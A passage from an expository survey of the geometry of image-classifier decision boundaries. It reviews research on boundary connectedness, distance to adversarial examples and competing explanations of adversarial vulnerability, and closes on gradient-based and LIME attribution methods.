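S(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)P + u(1 − v)Q + uvR + (1 − u)vT,

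with u and v between 0 and 1. They checked the labels on a grid of points across this surface. If any point had the wrong label, they divided the surface into four patches, moved new interior corners with wrong labels back into the region by steps like DeepFool's, and checked each patch in the same way. The loop itself stayed fixed.

A patch passed if every grid point had the right label, or if its four corners did and it was no more than half a grey level across. This size is the root-mean-square difference over all the colour values, so two images that differ by half a grey level everywhere are half a grey level apart. The researchers counted the loop as unresolved if any patch still met neither condition at the fourteenth level of division.

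They tested six ImageNet networks with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels.

| Network | Loops filled | Filled without division | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
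| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

All 6,000 loops passed, and none needed more than ten levels of division. For 37 of them, the researchers first had to replace one or two invalid starting images. The three newer networks, in the last three rows, needed fewer patches, but the number depends heavily on the loop. For about one class in five in two of the networks, joining the same four images in a different order changed whether the first surface passed.

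Loops are much harder to fill in untrained networks. Swaminathan and Akgün trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 twice, reaching about 68 per cent accuracy each time, and filled all 2,000 loops they drew. A network with random weights gives nearly every image the same label, so for the untrained networks they subtracted from each class score its average over the test images. Two random networks then had enough labels for 1,520 loops, of which 877 were filled and 643 remained unresolved. The median number of patches was above 60,000, compared with about 8,000 for the trained networks. The adjustment itself changes the decision regions, so training may not account for the whole difference.

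To check that their test could fail, the researchers also applied it to an artificial region with a known hole. Two of the region's 3,072 coordinates are confined to a ring, and the others can take any value. A loop that stayed on one side of the ring passed immediately. A loop around a hole with a radius of 12 grey levels remained unresolved, with 14,732 patches still failing at the last level. Loops around smaller holes, down to a radius of half a grey level, also remained unresolved. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the procedure missed the hole and filled the loop.

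### What sampling at a finite resolution cannot show

Changing every colour value by half a grey level moves an image with 150,528 coordinates by 0.5/255 × √150,528 ≈ 0.76 in L2. The median L2 distance to the boundary of a standard ResNet-50 is smaller, below 0.56. A patch that passed because of its size can therefore be wider than the distance from a typical photograph to the boundary, and another class region could run through it undetected.

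Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of the Swin-T surfaces more densely, testing 8,450 points, and found six with the wrong label, all in patches that had passed because of their size. A finer threshold would miss fewer such points but require more patches. For loops that passed at every threshold, reducing the threshold from one grey level to an eighth of a grey level multiplied the number of patches by 36. At the finest threshold, 3 of 121 attempts failed because the procedure could not move a corner back into the region.

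The label could change between two grid points, however fine the grid. Sampling has limits too. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of photographs all have a path between them, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 0.3 per cent of such pairs lack one. But an isolated pocket that contains no photographs would never appear in the sample. Swaminathan and Akgün also allowed colour values outside the valid range, so some of their surfaces may leave the cube of possible images. An unresolved loop does not prove that there is a hole, because a better search might fill it.

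### How a connected region can lie close to its boundary everywhere

A class region can be connected and still have its boundary close to every image in it. Suppose a classifier labels a 32×32 colour image "cat" exactly when its first coordinate is between 0.50 and 0.52. The "cat" region is then a sheet 0.02 thick in one direction and 1 wide in the other 3,071. It is connected, has no holes and contains the straight line between any two of its points, yet every image in it is at most 0.01 from the boundary. A step in a random direction typically moves an image through the sheet's thickness by only about 1/55 of the step's length, so a step from the middle must typically be about half a unit long to leave the region.

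This sheet fills only 2 per cent of the cube, but regions that together fill the whole space can also be thin. For example, two interlocking combs, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog", could cover a square, with teeth and backs all 0.02 thick. Each comb is connected and has no holes, and no point in either is more than about 0.02 from the other. But a path from one tooth to another must go down to the comb's back and up again, whereas the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found were nearly straight. Their results fit a region that, like the sheet, is wide in most directions and thin in a few.

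### The size of the boundary

A folded boundary has more area than a flat one, so a boundary's area is a measure of its complexity. Burfitt and colleagues estimated this area by counting how many of 100,000 random points fell in a thin band around the boundary. They counted a point as inside the band if a single gradient step of fixed L-infinity length changed its label. They also proved that for a randomly oriented flat boundary in many dimensions, the ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance hardly varies, so using one distance instead of the other should change all the measurements by nearly the same factor.

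They drew points from the whole cube, from small cubes around training images, and from small cubes around boundary points on lines between training images of different classes. They left the whole cube out of their comparison because it was too noisy. To get networks of different accuracy, they varied the dropout rate in the last hidden layer, which is the probability that training switches off each unit there. They trained ten networks at each rate from 0 to 0.5.

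For convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The boundary between the classes generally grew as dropout increased, so more accurate networks did not have a smaller boundary everywhere.

Fully connected networks showed no such consistent pattern. On MNIST, the boundary near the training images was again smallest around the best dropout rate, but the boundary between classes shrank with one training algorithm and grew with another. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was highest where the boundary between classes was largest.

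Burfitt and colleagues conclude that a smoother boundary is associated with better performance when the architecture suits the data. Their evidence supports this for boundaries near the training images of small convolutional networks. The counts are lower bounds because one gradient step can miss a nearby boundary. In most of the experiments, they also trained longer when they raised the dropout rate, so those experiments don't isolate the effect of dropout.

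### Whether separately trained networks agree

Two networks with the same accuracy can have different boundaries. If each labels 95 per cent of the test images correctly, they may make exactly the same errors or disagree on as many as 10 per cent of the images. The boundaries can differ partly because the initial weights and the order of the training images are random.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared pictures of the decision regions of different networks. Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries, but training the same architecture repeatedly produced very similar ones, especially when the network was wide (had many units in each layer). Very narrow and very wide networks had highly reproducible boundaries and relatively few decision regions. Somepalli and colleagues relate the effect of width to double descent,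 in which test error falls as networks grow, rises near the size at which they can only just fit the training data, and then falls again.

Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, compare the score gaps from repeated training runs instead of their labels. If the gaps follow different distributions, the runs have learned different functions, even if their accuracy is the same. This comparison does not show whether the boundaries coincide, because score gaps can change without the boundary moving.

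### Generating borderline images

The boundary point nearest to a photograph usually looks just like it. To see which images are ambiguous to a network, researchers can instead generate realistic images near the boundary between two chosen classes. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) developed a method for this called DeepDIG, which uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it.

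To find a borderline image between cars and birds, the method first trains an autoencoder to reproduce car images with changes that make the classifier label them "bird". A second autoencoder turns these outputs into similar images that the classifier labels "car" again. The method then repeatedly halves the line segment between the two outputs until the softmax values for "car" and "bird" differ by less than 0.0001. If those two classes share nearly all the probability, their scores before softmax then differ by less than about 0.0002, but the distance to the boundary also depends on how steeply that difference changes with the image.

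The halving fails if it reaches a point in a third class. The table shows how often it succeeded with DeepDIG's pairs, with randomly paired training images, and with pairs that are close together in the network's internal features.

| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Pairs with similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
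| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

Karimi and colleagues judged by eye that DeepDIG's images looked more natural than those from the other two methods, which often looked like two pictures laid on top of each other, such as trousers over a pullover. However, the images DeepDIG made from CIFAR-10 lost their colours.

They also measured how complicated a boundary is by drawing straight lines between pairs of the borderline images and counting how often the label changed along each line. A folded boundary would produce more changes than a flat one. The result applies to the part of the boundary that the autoencoders can reach, which may differ from the part nearest to ordinary photographs.

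### What two-dimensional pictures hide

Researchers often picture decision regions by taking the plane through three images and colouring each point by its predicted label. For images with 150,528 coordinates, the plane covers only two dimensions of pixel space. If it is randomly oriented, a unit vector towards the nearest boundary point has a projection of length about √(2/150,528) = 0.0036 onto it. A flat boundary 0.56 away would then appear about 150 away in the plane, farther than a typical second photograph. A plane through photographs may capture even less of that direction, since in the CIFAR-10 networks of Fawzi and colleagues the differences between photographs lay mostly outside the sensitive directions.

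A plane can be chosen to contain the direction to the nearest boundary point, but a plot of that plane may be too coarse to show the distance clearly. If a plot 1,000 pixels wide spans the 130 units between two photographs, a boundary 0.56 units from one of them is only about four pixels away from it. Plots for two networks could therefore look alike even if their boundaries are at quite different distances from a photograph.

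Slices can also make a connected region look fragmented. In one slice that Fawzi and colleagues published, the straight line between two photographs with the same label passes through four other regions, but a slightly bent path outside the plane stays in the original region. Likewise, a hole in a slice may be a bubble in the full space, so that a loop around the hole can slide over it by leaving the plane.

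The choice of images also affects what a slice shows. A lemma in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* covers networks whose outputs change slowly. For example, if an output between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.09 per unit of L2 distance, it lies within 0.1 of its median for more than 99.9 per cent of 32×32 colour images made of random pixels. A slice through such images would show almost no variation, even if the network distinguishes photographs well. The outputs of standard networks can change much faster near photographs, so this limit does not apply to those networks.

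Projected boundary maps assign each image in a set a position on a flat map, usually so that similar images are close together. The software then constructs an image for each position in the space between them and colours the position by the label the classifier gives that image. Many different images correspond to the same position, but the map shows the label of only one. A photograph and its adversarial example can therefore have the same position even though they lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

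## Why the boundary passes so near ordinary images

Researchers disagree about why ordinary training puts the decision boundary so close to photographs. The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart that a classifier could keep its boundary 27 grey levels from every image. Some researchers attribute the closeness to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, which affects every classifier. Others attribute it to how networks compute, which patterns the training images contain, or how networks store those patterns.

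### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any set that fills a sizeable share of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For example, a random black-and-white image of 10,000 pixels has about 5,000 white pixels, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a classifier labels an image "dark" if it has fewer than 5,000 white pixels, as nearly half of all images do. To keep this label under every change of 150 pixels, an image must have fewer than 4,850 white pixels, which is three standard deviations below the average. Only about 0.3 per cent of the "dark" images do. An isoperimetric theorem, which gives the smallest boundary a set of a given size can have, shows that no other class of the same size would have more images that keep their label under every such change.

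Because of the same geometry, even rare errors can lie close to many inputs. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a result that if a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of all n-bit strings, an attacker can raise the error to 50 per cent by changing a number of bits proportional to √n. For an image of 10,000 black-and-white pixels, this is roughly 120 pixels.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit of this kind for colour images and any classifier. Take images of n×n pixels with h colour channels, and a class that contains at most half of all possible images. For any fraction q, fewer than q of the images in the class keep their label under every change to

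2 + n √((h/2) ln(2/q))

colour values. At most one class can contain more than half of all images, so the theorem covers all the others. With n = 224, h = 3 and q = 0.01, the formula gives 2 + 224 × 2.819 = 633.5. Fewer than 1 per cent of the images therefore keep their label under every change of 633 values, which is 0.4 per cent of the 150,528 values in an image.

For L2 distance and b bits per colour value, the limit is

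√(2 ln(2/q)) + 2n√h / 2ᵇ.

For 8-bit images this is 3.26 + 3.03 = 6.29. The second term shrinks as the number of bits grows, so with unlimited gradations the limit is 3.26, however many pixels the image has.

The proof is by contradiction. Two images are connected if they differ in exactly one colour value, so the number of steps between any two images is their L0 distance. Suppose that 1 per cent of the "cat" images kept their label under every change of up to 633 values. Then every image within 633 steps of them would also be a "cat" image. But the isoperimetric theorem for such networks implies that this larger set is more than 100 times the size of the original 1 per cent, and so contains more images than the whole "cat" class.

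Dai and Gifford also showed that no limit valid for every classifier can be much lower. If a classifier compares an image's total brightness with the midpoint, at least half of the images in one of its classes keep their label no matter which 46 values are changed, or how. The general limit for half of a class is about 325 values. Both numbers grow in proportion to n, while the number of values in an image grows with n².

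The theorem gives equal weight to every possible image, and nearly all possible images are noise. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that a classifier could be robust on all of them without contradicting the theorem. Even if the limit applied to photographs, it would be loose. For half of a class, the L2 limit is 4.7, more than eight times the perturbation of 0.56 that is enough to change most of a standard ResNet-50's labels.

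Dai and Gifford accept that the limit also applies to people. They imagine a person who labels images on a screen and leaves random static unlabelled. The labelled images fill less than half of the space of possible images, so a small change to nearly any of them can produce an image that the person would not label. They illustrate this with line drawings, since changing relatively few pixel values can make a parachute appear in static. But if people and networks face the same limit, that limit cannot explain why networks change their labels after alterations that people do not notice.

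### Theorems that assume a distribution of images

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise when a classifier of high-dimensional data has a low but non-zero error rate. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. Several networks labelled most random points correctly, yet most of these points were close to a mislabelled one.

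The isoperimetric theorem for spheres explains how rare errors can be close to most points. Of all error sets with a given area, a round cap is farthest from the other points (*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, 2019). On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/55. A polar cap with 0.1 per cent of the area begins 3.09 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.056. Even with all the errors in this cap, half of all points are within about 0.056 of an error, while the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, is 0.3 away.

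The argument applies only to classifiers that make ordinary errors. A classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors on the spheres, and its boundary is 0.15 from every point. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data, whereas standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly when the spheres have many dimensions. Ordinary errors do not determine how far the boundary is from photographs either. Adversarially trained networks make more errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than standard networks do, yet their boundaries are farther from the images.

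*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theorems that rely on a classifier's ordinary errors from those that hold even for a classifier with none. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) summarises a theorem of the second kind, about images from a generator, a function that turns d random numbers into an image. If the numbers follow normal distributions, they form a vector of length about √d, but no classifier can resist changes to this vector of a fixed length that does not grow with d. If the generator moves the image by at most L for each unit of change in the vector, these changes move the image by at most a fixed multiple of L.

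The same paper objects that people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors. Changing the random numbers may also produce an image that actually shows something else, in which case a new label is correct.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), call their title's question ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the size of the allowed changes and the measure of distance. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, but they suspect that the limits for complex images are much worse than intuition suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that concentration of measure alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

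### Ordinary error and boundary susceptibility

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the two ways in which a classifier with two labels can fail under attack. Write E₀ for its ordinary excess error, which is its error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. Write Eᵣ for its error rate under the worst changes of L2 length up to r, minus the same lowest rate. The boundary susceptibility Bᵣ is the probability that an input has another input with a different predicted label within distance r. For every classifier and every distribution of inputs,

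½(E₀ + Bᵣ) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + Bᵣ.

If the classifier gives the same label to every input within distance r of a given input, an attacker cannot change the label, and only the ordinary excess error counts. At a susceptible input, the attacker can always cause an error. Even the best classifier may be wrong there up to half of the time, because the correct label may be uncertain, so the excess error is between ½ and 1.

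A classifier that makes no errors on ordinary images can therefore still fail badly under attack, as the day-and-night classifier with its threshold at 0.21 does when someone slightly brightens the night photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also show how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose a small region of one class lies inside a larger region of another. A classifier can ignore the small region and mislabel the inputs in it, or keep it and leave the inputs around its edge vulnerable to attack. They prove that for some attack sizes, no method that learns ordinary classification at the best possible rate also achieves the best rate under attack. This result assumes that inputs occur throughout the cube, but photographs do not. The inequality doesn't require this assumption, but it only measures how many inputs are near the boundary and doesn't explain why they are there.

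### Near-linear networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. They argued that a network behaves almost linearly around an image, and that an image has so many coordinates that changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the scores. The success of attacks that take a single step along the signs of the gradient seemed to confirm this.

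Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the first premise with a method that finds every linear piece of a ReLU network along a line between two inputs. It follows the line through the network layer by layer. A layer that only takes weighted sums and adds constants keeps the line straight. At a ReLU layer, the method cuts the line wherever a unit switches on or off, then sends each part through the next layer.

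They applied it to the lines between test images and adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. These lines crossed many linear pieces, whereas each image and its adversarial example would lie on the same piece if the premise were strictly true. For normally trained networks on one of their datasets, the median line towards an adversarial example crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

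The gradient at an image is a poor description of the network even a short distance away. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250 per cent. This result also counts against a weaker version of the premise, in which neighbouring pieces have nearly the same gradient.

The gradient can still help find the boundary. Its component along the attack direction can stay large even when its other components change greatly. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, following the gradient's direction reached the boundary at a point that was, on average, almost as near as the nearest flip point. The second premise also still holds, because many small effects can add up along a bent path as well as a straight one.

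Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks have up to five times fewer linear pieces around images than ordinary networks do, so linearity in itself does not cause fragility. A linear function is fragile only if it is steep, and the linearity account does not explain why training makes the network's function steep in directions that people ignore.

### Predictive but fragile features

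In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but can be erased or reversed by a small change. A classifier trained to lower its loss learns to use any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. An adversarial change replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another.

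They supported this with a relabelling experiment, which *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes for two classes, cats and guacamole. They first trained a network on correctly labelled pictures. They then altered each cat picture slightly until this network labelled it "guacamole", and each guacamole picture until the network labelled it "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on only the altered pictures, with the new labels. Every training label looked wrong to a person, yet the second network labelled unaltered test pictures with good accuracy.

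On this account, the altered guacamole pictures contained faint cat patterns that also appear in real cat pictures, and the second network learned them. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes are meaningless noise that exploits a fault in one network.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues tested the related idea that a network's boundary lies near images only in directions that help distinguish the training classes. They first trained a network on artificial data with 100 coordinates, in which one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction, but 12.4 when the search was restricted to the other 99. In three random directions chosen from those 99, it was 102.

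Researchers measured how far real images lie from the boundary in different directions, using the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns from low frequencies (broad shading) to high ones (fine texture). In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer in low-frequency directions than in high-frequency ones. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. The pattern of distances largely reversed, so it came from the data and not only from the architecture.

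On CIFAR-10 the boundary was fairly close at all frequencies. When the researchers trained a new network on images with the high frequencies removed, its boundary was far away in the high-frequency directions. Training a network on the full images and then for a few more epochs on the filtered ones had the same effect. The network trained on filtered images still labelled 89.7 per cent of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for the original network. The original network labelled only 27.5 per cent of the filtered images correctly.

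These experiments are strong evidence because the researchers changed the data and the boundary moved as they expected. But the experiments explain the direction in which the boundary is close better than they explain how close it is. In the artificial data, the network relied on one informative direction, and its boundary was still well away from the inputs. An explanation for photographs must add that some informative patterns are extremely faint, or that the network responds to them too strongly.

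### Data with few dimensions

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than pixel space allows. Researchers often describe them as lying on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that there are many directions off such a surface in which to construct adversarial examples. A network can learn to label points on the surface correctly and still mislabel points just beside it.

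Suppose, in two dimensions, that every cat picture is at (0, 0) and every dog picture is at (1, 0). The boundary x = 0.5 lies 0.5 from each. The tilted boundary x + 10y = 0.5 passes only 0.5/√101 ≈ 0.05 from each, but it still classifies every training picture correctly because none of them varies in y. Tanay and Griffin made this kind of argument in 2016 as an alternative to the linearity account.

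Shamir and colleagues describe how training might produce such a boundary. In their account, the boundary first moves close to the whole surface of images, which they call clinging. It then bends slightly to one side or the other of each group of training images, creating shallow dimples. Because the network's scores change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the surface, gentle bends are enough to give neighbouring images different labels, but a short step in that direction also changes an image's label.

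They saw both phases when they trained small networks on points from a line in the plane and from a flat surface in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. On simpler datasets, Mickisch and colleagues found that the distance rose before it fell, which does not fit this sequence.

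To test the role of perpendicular directions, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface of images with an autoencoder and restricted attacks to directions either along or perpendicular to it. Perpendicular attacks needed changes only slightly larger than unrestricted ones, while attacks along the surface needed much larger changes. The changes along the surface also looked meaningful. For example, to turn a plane into a bird, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings.

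They also report that ordinary adversarial changes are mostly perpendicular to the surface. This is weaker evidence than the difference between the distances that the restricted attacks needed, because a random change would usually be mostly perpendicular too. If the surface has a hundredth as many dimensions as pixel space, a random change has only about a tenth of its length along the surface.

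The dimpled boundary could also explain the relabelling experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary passes one unit below the cat pictures and one unit above the guacamole pictures, with "cat" on its upper side. The attack moves each cat picture two units down and each guacamole picture two units up. The second network's boundary must then lie below the images now labelled "cat" and above those now labelled "guacamole". If it stays one unit from each, it lies where the first network's boundary was, and the second network labels unaltered cat pictures correctly. Shamir and colleagues say this need not contradict the fragile-feature account.

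Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the other side of the boundary. They study the set of all inputs to which a network gives a class with a softmax value above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the value exceeds 0.9. They then measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

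(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along perpendicular principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples lie on a line, and equals the number of coordinates if they spread equally in all directions.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. The researchers conclude that each class region fills so much of pixel space that every image is close to every class. As they predicted, across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with lower ratios that were farther from random noise. Even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250. Samples resembled real objects, such as horses and dogs, only for the classes with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks.

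However, a high ratio and a short distance are partly the same finding. The starting noise already spreads equally in all directions, so if a short step from it reaches the class region, the samples keep nearly the full ratio. The researchers' mathematical model also gives unrealistic distances. It treats a class region as an ellipsoid, and even an ellipsoid with the full number of dimensions is about √50 ≈ 7 from a random point, far more than the 0.35 within which a standard CIFAR-10 network changes most of its labels.

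### Features that share directions

Inside a network, each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, or a vector. Many researchers think that networks represent features, such as "fur" or "wheel", as directions in this space. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The network reads feature j as

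aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because an image contains only a few features at once. But if 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the network's reading for "cat" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

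In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied the amount of superposition in small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

In ResNet-18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because no method exists for controlling superposition in such networks. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output as a combination of a few features, and took a low reconstruction error as a sign of little superposition. Adversarially trained networks had lower errors. Gorton and Lewis know of no other explanation, but under the fragile-feature account, the errors could also be lower because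 a network that doesn't respond to faint patterns has fewer features to reconstruct.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task in which the researchers could compute the correct label after any change to an input. Each input lists the evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. When the network had to compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there were classes, attacks could change the network's label without changing the correct one. When it had one number per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size of change the researchers tested.

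The experiment also bears on why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, a question Shamir and colleagues left open. When evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks on one network also fooled another. When strong correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98 per cent did.

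To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 that compressed each image into a few numbers just before the last layer. They used the last layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight classes. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the networks used two numbers and 0.16 when they used ten, one for each class.

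Attacks still succeeded against the networks with ten numbers, so overlap in the last layer is not necessary for vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for it. The correlation also shows which scores an attack changes, but it doesn't measure how far the image was from the boundary.

### Compatible accounts and tests between them

Several of these accounts can be true at once because they describe different parts of the same process. Faint patterns in the data may determine which directions a network uses, and superposition may determine how strongly those directions affect the wrong scores. An attacker can then use the gradient to combine them. Shamir and colleagues also suggest that the fragile features correspond to directions perpendicular to the surface of images. Concentration of measure limits how robust any classifier can be, but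 existing networks are fragile at much smaller distances than the known limits require.

If the boundary clings to the surface of images, it should be close in directions in which the training images do not vary at all. It should be far away in those directions if, as in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' account, networks form boundaries only where the training data contain informative patterns. Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 created such directions, and the boundary was far away in them. This is evidence against clinging as a general rule, although the surface of images is curved, so the boundary could still cling in directions perpendicular to it within the remaining frequencies.

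To tell whether fragile features or interference puts the boundary so close, researchers would have to keep the training images the same and vary how much room a network has to store features. Extra room should make little difference if the fragility comes from the images, but it should move the boundary farther from them if the cause is interference, as happened in the artificial task. The transformers with ten numbers don't settle which cause is responsible, because their earlier layers may still have stored features in overlapping directions.

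Salvatore and colleagues' account could be tested by training a network directly to shrink its class regions, without showing it any adversarial examples. None of their 18 networks was trained this way. If such training produced robust networks, it would show that the size of the regions is a cause of fragility and not merely a by-product of the boundary's position.

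## Gradient maps and local linear models near a boundary

Many local explanations of image classifiers are attributions, which give each pixel or region a weight. For an image very close to a decision boundary, the right gradient accurately shows which small changes will alter the label. But the weights can reverse when the image crosses the boundary, and a linear model fitted around the image can give very different weights depending on the size of the area it covers.

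### Four methods and the questions they answer

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. It shows which pixels would change the score fastest if altered slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced such maps for image networks and used them to help outline objects in photographs.

Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), measures how much each pixel contributed to the difference in score between the image and a baseline, often a black image. With f for the score, x for the image and x′ for the baseline, the weight of coordinate i is

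(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, and the weights add up to f(x) − f(x′). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the original claim that only this method satisfies certain axioms, including that two networks with identical outputs get identical weights. Other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four other sets of axioms, each of which only this method satisfies within a class of methods.

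*SmoothGrad* (2017) makes saliency maps less speckled by averaging the maps for many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. The averaged map shows how each pixel affects the score on average in a neighbourhood of the image. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of colour values. Some noisy values then fall outside the valid range, which *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies as a further source of speckle. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that keeps every copy within the range.

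LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the network's outputs. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, set out the procedure for images. The software divides the image into regions of similar pixels and makes many altered copies. In each copy it keeps or replaces every region at random, with equal probability. The replacement is a reference value, such as black or the region's average colour. The software then chooses the weights v that minimise

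the average of π(z)(f(z) − v·z)², plus λ‖v‖².

Here z has a 1 for each region kept and a 0 for each region replaced, and f(z) is the network's probability for the chosen class. The factor π(z) = exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of regions replaced and σ is the kernel width, makes copies with more replaced regions count less. The last term penalises large weights. LIME estimates how much each region adds to the probability compared with its replacement.

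The methods can disagree even when the classifier is linear. The table shows their results for the image (1, 0.6) in the earlier two-pixel example, where the score for "light" minus the score for "dark" is 3a + 4b − 5. Here, LIME treats each pixel as a region and fits the score difference, with a constant term and no penalty.

| Method | Weight of a | Weight of b |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map or SmoothGrad | 3 | 4 |
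| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 3 | 2.4 |
| LIME, black replacement | 3 | 2.4 |

Pixel b has the larger gradient, so a small change to it affects the score more, but pixel a contributes more compared with a black image because it is brighter.

Tan and colleagues show that gradient maps can be derived from local linear models. If LIME adds Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of replacing regions, and drops the penalty and the factor π, the coefficients of the best-fitting linear model form the SmoothGrad map. As the noise shrinks to zero, this map approaches the plain gradient.

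### The gradient as the normal to the boundary

Let z be a flip point where exactly two classes, A and B, tie, and let D be the score for A minus the score for B. All nearby boundary points have D = 0, so a very small step along the boundary leaves D unchanged. If the scores are smooth at z, the gradient of D is therefore perpendicular to the boundary there. Moving in this perpendicular direction, called the normal, crosses the boundary in the shortest L2 distance.

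In a ReLU network, the gradient of D is constant within each polytope. If an image is in the same polytope as its nearest boundary point, the gradient at the image is therefore exactly normal to the boundary at that point. This holds for all inputs close enough to a flip point inside a polytope, so the gradient indicates the boundary's orientation most reliably for the inputs nearest to the boundary.

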